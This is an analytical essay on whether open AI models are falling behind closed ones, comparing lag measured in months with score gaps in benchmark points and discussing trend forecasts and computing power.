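Closed models have improved much faster in some months than in others. On Epoch AI's index, the closed record rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and by 3.9 points in the three months from GPT-5.4 Pro to Claude Fable 5. A three-month lag was therefore a much smaller gap in capability in early 2024 than in mid-2026. This complicates the dispute over whether open models are falling further behind, because the answer can depend on whether the gap is measured in months or points.

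### Converting points to months

Suppose the closed frontier rises steadily by v points a month. L months ago, it was v × L points lower than it is today. If the best open model is now at that level, the score gap is v × L, so dividing the gap by the speed gives the lag:

lag ≈ score gap ÷ speed of the closed frontier

The speed of open models doesn't appear in the formula. It affects how the lag will change, but not how long the lag is today.

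Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, improved by 6 points a year. The average gap of 8 points in early 2026 therefore equals about 7 months of progress at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one.

Epoch AI's published lag for the same 8-point gap is four months, or six if ties don't count as catching up. At the measured speed of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, and the tie rule explains most of the difference between four and seven. If the typical error in the difference between two scores is 2 points, which is plausible, an open model can tie with a past leader that scores up to 3.3 points higher. That leaves 4.7 points of the gap, or 4.0 months at 14 points a year. Because counting ties shortens the lag but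 doesn't change the score gap, dividing 8 points by four months gives 24 points a year, far above the measured 14.

The six-month figure has no such allowance and is close to what the formula gives. The remaining difference can come from applying a long-run speed to one short period. In Epoch AI's May scores, the closed record rose by 9.2 points in the six and a half months from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes 5.7 months. Measuring the pace from GPT-5, two months earlier, gives 7.3 months, because the record hardly moved between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro.

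### When the formula fails

The formula assumes steady progress, so it can be badly wrong just after a large jump. On 11 September 2024, the best open model, Llama 3.1 405B, was 1.0 point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out 2.7 months earlier. The next day OpenAI released o1-mini, and the gap grew to 7.7 points while the lag grew by one day. Dividing 7.7 points by the speed would have given a lag of 6.6 to 15 months, depending on which of Epoch AI's two speeds applied.

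The formula also fails when the closed frontier stays flat for a long time, as it did after GPT-4. The table shows seven open models that set records, using Epoch AI's September scores. Each lag runs from the release of the first closed model with a higher score to the release of the open model. The last column gives the number of closed models that had by then set records above the open model's score.

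| Open model | Release | Lag | Score gap | Closed records above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 13.8 months | 3.0 points | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.1 months | 1.0 point | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 months | 3.0 points | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.5 months | 6.6 points | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5.0 months | 7.6 points | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6.9 months | 10.5 points | 6 |
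| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 months | 5.2 points | 3 |

DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-R1 were both 3 points behind the best closed model, but one model's lag was more than twelve times the other's. Between DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K3, the lag fell by two thirds while the score gap grew by about 70%. Under the formula, the lag falls whenever the speed of the closed frontier grows by a larger factor than the score gap does.

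The early scores are uncertain, though. The 90% interval for DeepSeek-V2's score, 119.0 to 127.1, includes GPT-4's score, so DeepSeek-V2's lag could have been much shorter than 13.8 months.

### Denser months

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point informally when Kimi K3 came out. He wrote that open models were fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now," and doubted that they were fewer product cycles behind. The table partly supports him, since DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K3 each had three closed records above them, though their lags in months were very different. Counting records is a crude measure, because a developer can release the same progress as one large improvement or several small ones.

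How much more progress a month now contains depends on the measure. The speeds of 6 and 14 points a year imply that a recent month contains 2.3 times as much progress as an earlier one. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the growth of its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while the growth of METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

That disagreement shows an advantage of measuring the gap in months rather than points. Claims that progress has sped up, or that the score gap has widened, assume that a point represents the same improvement near the top of the scale as near the bottom. Measuring the lag in months doesn't require this assumption, because stretching the scale, even unevenly, would leave the lag unchanged. Months are therefore a more reliable measure of how long ago closed models reached a given level, but a poor measure of how much better those models are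 now.

### What an eight-month lag can mean

CAISI's scale gives a clearer idea of how much better one model is than another. A gap of d points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(d/400), so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro gives it about 14 times the odds.

If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 14 gives GPT-5.5 odds of 14 to 9, which is a 61% chance. The same calculation gives very different improvements on easier and harder tasks:

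| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The gap may not matter much for a task that V4 Pro already solves 90% of the time, but on a task that it solves once in a hundred attempts, GPT-5.5 would succeed about once in eight.

The same lag in months can correspond to different gaps in capability. CAISI's headline lag of eight months comes from matching V4 Pro with GPT-5. Closed models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so V4 Pro was about 460 points behind. Had closed models improved half as fast, the lag would have been the same, but the gap would have been about 230 points. The best closed model would then have solved 79% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, instead of 93%.

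These percentages apply to single tasks, and the difference between whole benchmark scores is usually smaller. V4 Pro scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, well short of 93%. A benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither solves often, which narrows the difference between their averages. If V4 Pro solved half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, it would average 46% and GPT-5.5 only 61%.

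### Six answers about the trend

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (February 2026) put the lag at about six months and judged that it was holding steady. This surprised him, because he had expected closed developers' much larger resources to have widened the gap by then. Lambert builds open models and advocates for them, so he had little reason to understate their progress. But he gave no calculation, so his view is best treated as an informed impression.

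Others have found a growing lag, a shrinking one and a constant one. They have also measured different things:

| Source | Trend | Unit | Did the method stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Growing | Points | Yes, within its chart |
| Artificial Analysis index | Roughly constant | Points | Yes, within one version of the index |
| The 17-benchmark study | Growing since January 2025 | Months | Yes, but the benchmarks available changed |
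| UK AISI, hacking only | Shrinking | Months | Roughly, with the same institute testing similar skills |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 to May 2026 | Growing slightly | Months and points | No |
| Lambert | Steady | Months | No stated method |

Some of these answers are compatible. A six-month lag is a gap of 3 points when the closed frontier rises by 6 points a year, and 7 points when it rises by 14. Someone who compares 2023 with 2026 could therefore find a constant lag in months and a growing gap in points in the same data.

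That can't fully reconcile Lambert with CAISI. Epoch AI finds that the closed frontier has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024. If the frontier advances at a constant speed, a steady lag in months means a steady gap in capability, and the trend lines for open and closed models should be parallel. But CAISI's trend lines, which compare Chinese and American models, move apart.

Lines that move apart also imply a growing lag in months. If closed models improve by v points a month and open ones by w, the gap grows by v − w points a month. The lag in months is that gap divided by v, so it grows by 1 − w/v months every month. If open models improve 80% as fast as closed ones, they fall another 2.4 months behind each year. CAISI states that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months. That can't be true along the whole of two such lines, so it must describe an average or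 the most recent part.

The Decoder contrasted CAISI's widening gap with the steady one on the Artificial Analysis index. Their different scales may explain part of that contrast. Gaps between average test scores narrow as tests saturate, while CAISI's scale has no maximum. Suppose two models score 40% and 50% on tasks of equal difficulty, and their successors score 80% and 90%. The gap is 10 percentage points both times, so it would look constant on an averaged index. But the better model's odds of success rise from 1.5 to 2.25 times the other's, so the gap would widen on CAISI's scale.

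*How far behind is open-source AI?* converts the Artificial Analysis scores to months and shows yet another trend, with the lag falling from nearly ten months to about three, although the chart's early points are unreliable. A roughly constant gap in scores is consistent with a falling lag in months if the closed frontier has sped up.

### Where the trend starts

The 17-benchmark study is the best evidence that the lag, measured in months, has grown. It used one method throughout and found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The pattern was the same on public and private benchmarks, which have no tests in common, so it is less likely to come from a few odd benchmarks.

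But starting from January 2025 makes growth easy to show, because R1 was only 1.1 months behind on Epoch AI's September scores and almost any later open model looks worse beside it. Measured from DeepSeek-V2, eight months earlier, the lag has shrunk. The lags since late 2025 show no clear trend either, going from 7.5 months for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 5.0, 6.9 and 4.4 for the later models in the table above. The lag has probably grown since R1, but that is partly because R1 was unusually close.

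UK AISI instead found that the lag on hacking tests shrank, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. thezvi reads this as roughly the same gap in ability, since progress had sped up everywhere. At the midpoints of those ranges, the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5, so the gap in hacking ability would be unchanged if closed models were improving about 45% faster than before. That is possible, but he doesn't show that they were.

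The slight rise in Epoch AI's estimates of the lag is the weakest evidence of a change, because Epoch AI changed its procedure between the two estimates and the later figures, in both months and points, fall within the earlier intervals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published between the two estimates in April 2026, described the lag as roughly constant.

### Why extending the lines is a weak forecast

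CAISI's confidence bands show why it is risky to extend its lines to predict next year's lag, even if the lines are already moving apart. In its July assessment, CAISI fitted each line to the models that had set a national record, starting with OpenAI's o1, and shaded the region that contains all the plausible straight lines, meaning those not rejected at the 95% confidence level.

This kind of band is narrowest in the middle of the data and widens towards the ends. At time t, it extends above and below the fitted line by:

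W × s × √(1/n + (t − t̄)² ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here n is the number of models, s is their typical scatter around the line, tᵢ are their release dates, and t̄ is the average of those dates. W is a multiplier that depends on n and the confidence level. The second term under the root grows as t moves further from t̄.

Suppose a country has seven record-setting models, released three months apart, with a scatter of 40 points around their trend line. The uncertainty band extends 51 points either side of the line at the middle release, 93 points at the last release and 187 points a year later. Closed models gained about 54 CAISI points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 187 points is about three and a half months of progress. The other country's trend line has its own band, which makes the lag more uncertain.

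The band also covers only uncertainty about where the line lies. Individual models score above or below the line, so a forecast for the next model needs a wider range. Epoch AI calculates this range for the overall frontier by refitting its line to 500 resampled sets of scores and adding the scatter of models around each line. For 1 January 2027, the line reaches 170.0, with a 90% range from 166.2 to 176.4. That range is about 10 points wide, which is more than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

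One release can change the slopes considerably. From DeepSeek-R1 to GLM-5.2, the open record rose 8.8 points a year, while the closed record rose 13.4 points a year from o1 to Claude Fable 5. At those rates, the lag would grow by about 4.2 months a year. Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and raised the open rate to 11.9 points a year, which cuts the growth in the lag to 1.4 months a year. These rates use only the first and last models. A line fitted to every record would change less with a new release, but it would still change because there are so few records.

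Even a good range can be wrong if the trend changes. Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning passes through 134.3 in mid-December 2024, with a range that goes up to 139.2. OpenAI released o1 that month, and it scored 142.7. A forecast based on the old trend would have missed the largest change in the period.

### Computing power and the forecast

A better forecast would be based on the causes of the lag, and a shortage of computing power is probably the main one. Epoch AI considers whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power, including many Chinese and open-model developers, can keep up by using it more efficiently. They can invent better methods or copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can do both too. Training on the outputs of stronger models helps the followers more. Epoch AI guesses that this lets them use several times less computing power, which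 is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage.

A shortage of this kind needn't make the lag grow. Suppose every developer's computing power rises fivefold each year, and followers have effectively a third as much as the leaders after allowing for their savings. Followers would reach the leaders' current level in about eight months, and a year later they would still be about eight months behind. The lag would grow only if the ratio fell. Epoch AI tentatively thinks the ratio hasn't changed much so far, which would explain why the lag hasn't either.

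Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, for several reasons. American companies are building data centres on a very large scale, while export controls limit Chinese developers' access to chips. Closed developers could also keep their best models from the public, which would leave followers with weaker outputs to train on, or use those models to speed up their own research. The head of Z.ai, an open-model developer with no obvious interest in saying so, has suggested that the gap may be widening.

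The longer-term forecast is less certain, because Chinese developers may smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad or eventually get better domestic chips. The forecast for open models also depends on whether the leading developers keep publishing their weights, which cannot be predicted from a trend line.
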